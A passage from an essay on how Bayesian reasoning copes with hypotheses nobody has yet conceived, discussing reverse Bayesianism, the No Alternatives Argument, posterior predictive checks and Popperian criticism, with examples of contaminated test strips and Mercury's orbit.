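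The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø derived a similar rule in 2013 from a theory of rational choice. Under their "reverse Bayesianism", someone who becomes aware of a new possibility scales down the old probabilities to make room for it, keeping their ratios the same. The inspector has to apply this rule carefully. Contaminated strips would give five positives in either kind of kitchen, so if they caused the results, the tests are no evidence about hygiene. Once she thinks of contamination, the odds that the kitchen is careless should fall from 3.2 million to 1 to nearly even, unless the rest of the catch-all changes the odds. The ratio that stays fixed is between "careless, with working strips" and "careful, with working strips". Her old hypotheses didn't mention the strips, so she has to rewrite them before she can apply the rule. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object to reverse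 Bayesianism because a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones.

Giving new theories credit for old evidence carries another risk. People can always invent a hypothesis that fits all the data so far but predicts badly, and when it fails, they can invent another. Ordinary Bayesian inference is guaranteed to eventually predict as well as the true hypothesis if that hypothesis is on the list. Sterkenburg and De Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, prove that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses this guarantee, because an endless supply of overfitted new hypotheses can keep the reasoner's predictions from converging. Their repair sets each new hypothesis's probability for past data equal to the probability the reasoner gave those data at the time, so the new hypothesis gains no credit from them.

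The inspector would then give the strips explanation a starting probability of 0.01, against about 0.99 for a careless kitchen, ignoring the catch-all. Each further positive test would multiply its odds by 5, so it would take three to make it the more probable explanation. That is slow but tolerable when more dishes are easy to test. Under the same rule, general relativity would have gained no support from Mercury's orbit in 1915. The repair guards against theories tailored to the data by refusing every new theory credit for old evidence, even when its inventor didn't tailor it.

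### Comparing only the theories in hand

Salmon avoids the catch-all by comparing theories with each other instead of asking how probable each one is. The odds between two theories depend only on their own priors and likelihoods. In the table, the odds favour the strips over a careless kitchen by 69 to 1 in every column. Salmon also thought this was closer to how scientists work, since Thomas Kuhn had argued that they never abandon a theory until they have another to replace it. Alamino also limits the method to comparisons between theories.

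This works well for choosing between theories, but it doesn't tell a scientist whether to believe the winner. Salmon gives the example of the physicist David Brewster, who pointed out in 1831 that some gases block light of one precise colour but let through light of almost the same colour. Neither the wave theory nor the particle theory of light could explain this. A comparison would still have favoured the wave theory, which had much more support from other evidence. With hindsight, Salmon says, the catch-all was looking very strong, because the explanation came only with the physics of atoms.

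Kyle Stanford made such cases into a general argument in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). The usual pessimistic argument from history is about past theories, most of which turned out to be false, while Stanford's is about the scientists who held them. They repeatedly accepted a theory after eliminating every rival they could think of, but failed to conceive of others that the evidence supported equally well and that later scientists accepted. His main cases are nineteenth-century theories of heredity, including Darwin's. John Stuart Mill had already written, in a passage Manski quotes, that there are probably many rival hypotheses which "our minds are unfitted to conceive".

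Richard Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger in effect replied with *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015), which treats the failure to find a rival to a theory as evidence for it. Suppose a physicist assigns a probability of 0.2 to hardly any other theories meeting the known constraints, and 0.8 to many meeting them. The existing theory has a probability of 0.9 if it has hardly any rivals and 0.1 if it has many, so its overall probability is 0.26. Physicists then look hard for a rival and find none. If the chance of finding none is 0.9 when there are hardly any rivals and 0.4 when there are many, the probability of "hardly any" rises to 0.36, and that of the theory to 0.39.

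The argument is valid if the failed search affects the theory's probability only through the number of rivals. Its strength depends on the figure of 0.4, and Stanford's history is relevant to that figure. If scientists usually miss the alternatives even when there are many, it should be more like 0.85, and the theory's probability rises only from 0.26 to 0.27. For someone who is sure that there are always many rivals, the failed search gives the theory no support. I don't expect physicists to agree on these numbers for a theory such as string theory, for which the argument was partly designed.

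Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, apply a related idea to Mercury. They argue that old evidence supports a theory when we become more confident that no other theory can explain it. By 1915 astronomers had tried to explain Mercury's orbit with another planet, rings of matter and a flattened sun, and the failure of these explanations would be part of the case for Einstein's theory. But the claim that no other theory can explain the orbit also covers theories that nobody has formulated.

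### Rejecting a model without a rival

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi disagree that good Bayesian work consists of comparing listed theories. In *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013), they argue that statisticians rarely believe any of their models. Statisticians use Bayes' rule inside a model to estimate its parameters, then test the model by simulating new data from it. If the real data look different from the simulated data, they reject or extend the model. Gelman and Shalizi describe this as falsification, in a tradition close to Popper's, rather than updating.

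Suppose a coin lands heads ten times and then tails ten times. The model says that the tosses are independent and the coin has a fixed bias, with a uniform prior. Conditioning on the twenty tosses gives a bias close to 1/2, and nothing in that result looks wrong. The statistician now draws a bias from the posterior, simulates twenty tosses with it, and repeats this many times. The simulated sequences switch between heads and tails about 9 times on average. The real sequence switches once. Averaged over the posterior, the probability of one switch or none is

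2 × Σ B(11 + k, 31 − k)/B(11, 11) = 0.00053,

where k runs from 0 to 19 and B is the beta function, the integral of θ^(a−1)(1 − θ)^(b−1) from 0 to 1. Only about one simulated sequence in 1,900 is as streaky as the real one, so the model has a problem, and the statistician has found it without a rival model.

A Bayesian can reply that the statistician already had a rival model in mind. The independence model gives the same probability, 1 in 3.9 million, to every particular sequence with ten heads, so improbability alone can't count against it. The statistician counted switches because of a vague suspicion that tosses might resemble their neighbours. We can make that suspicion explicit with a model in which each toss repeats the previous one with an unknown probability, again with a uniform prior. This model gives the sequence a probability of 1/2 × 1/380, or 1 in 760, so the Bayes factor in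 its favour over independence is about 5,100.

Anyone can find a strange feature in a data set by looking long enough, and the reply explains why some checks make sense and others don't. But it doesn't show that the check was an update. Someone may have swapped the coin partway through. If the swap was equally likely after any toss and both biases have uniform priors, that model beats independence by about 2,100 to 1. But the count of switches gave reason to doubt independence before anyone had written down either model, and a vague suspicion has no likelihood to put into Bayes' theorem. Statisticians need a way to tell when to look beyond their list of models, and conditioning on that list can't provide one.

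The case of Mercury fits this description better than it fits the Bayes factor, at least until 1915. Charles Lane Poor's figure of 41.6 arc-seconds was about 20 standard deviations from what Newton's theory and the known planets implied, so no reasonable simulation would have produced it. For half a century, astronomers knew something was wrong but didn't know whether the error was in the law of gravity or the list of planets. They went on using Newton's theory because they had nothing better.

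### Conjecture and criticism

Popper and his followers think all of science works this way, by conjecture and criticism. The physicist David Deutsch, who defends this view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), adds that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning its details can't be changed without spoiling it. General relativity is a good explanation of Mercury's orbit in this sense, since it had no constant to adjust.

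*Popperian Decision making*, a forum post in this tradition, turns the view into a procedure. People may propose or criticise any idea, they discard whatever has been criticised, and they act on the idea that is left. If none is left, they settle for a less ambitious one. The post argues against probabilities by pointing to a regress. Anyone who gives a theory a probability of 99.999% needs a reason for that figure, then a reason for that reason, and so on. One commenter objects that the procedure would work just as smoothly for a computer that criticises every idea not printed on blue paper. The interesting problem is how to tell good criticisms from bad ones, and the procedure doesn't solve it.

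A Bayesian can accept much of this, including that Bayes' rule doesn't generate theories. When a critic complained that Bayesian methods don't provide a way to create hypotheses, Jaynes answered in *Probability Theory as Logic* that no other methods do either, and he called conceiving the right hypothesis the highest form of creativity. A Bayesian can also agree that a theory should make predictions that could prove false, and that scientists should try to find its faults. The regress is something of a problem for anyone who claims that priors need no defence.

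A Bayesian rejects the claim that surviving criticism gives no reason to expect success. The inspector has to decide today whether to close the restaurant, and odds of 69 to 1 that the strips are at fault are a good reason to fetch new strips first. A follower of Deutsch would probably do the same, because the case against the kitchen is open to a criticism that can't be answered. They differ more over a rival theory that agrees with general relativity about every observation so far but departs from it tomorrow. Deutsch would discard it as a bad explanation because its date of departure is easy to vary, and a Bayesian would give it a tiny prior for much the same reason.
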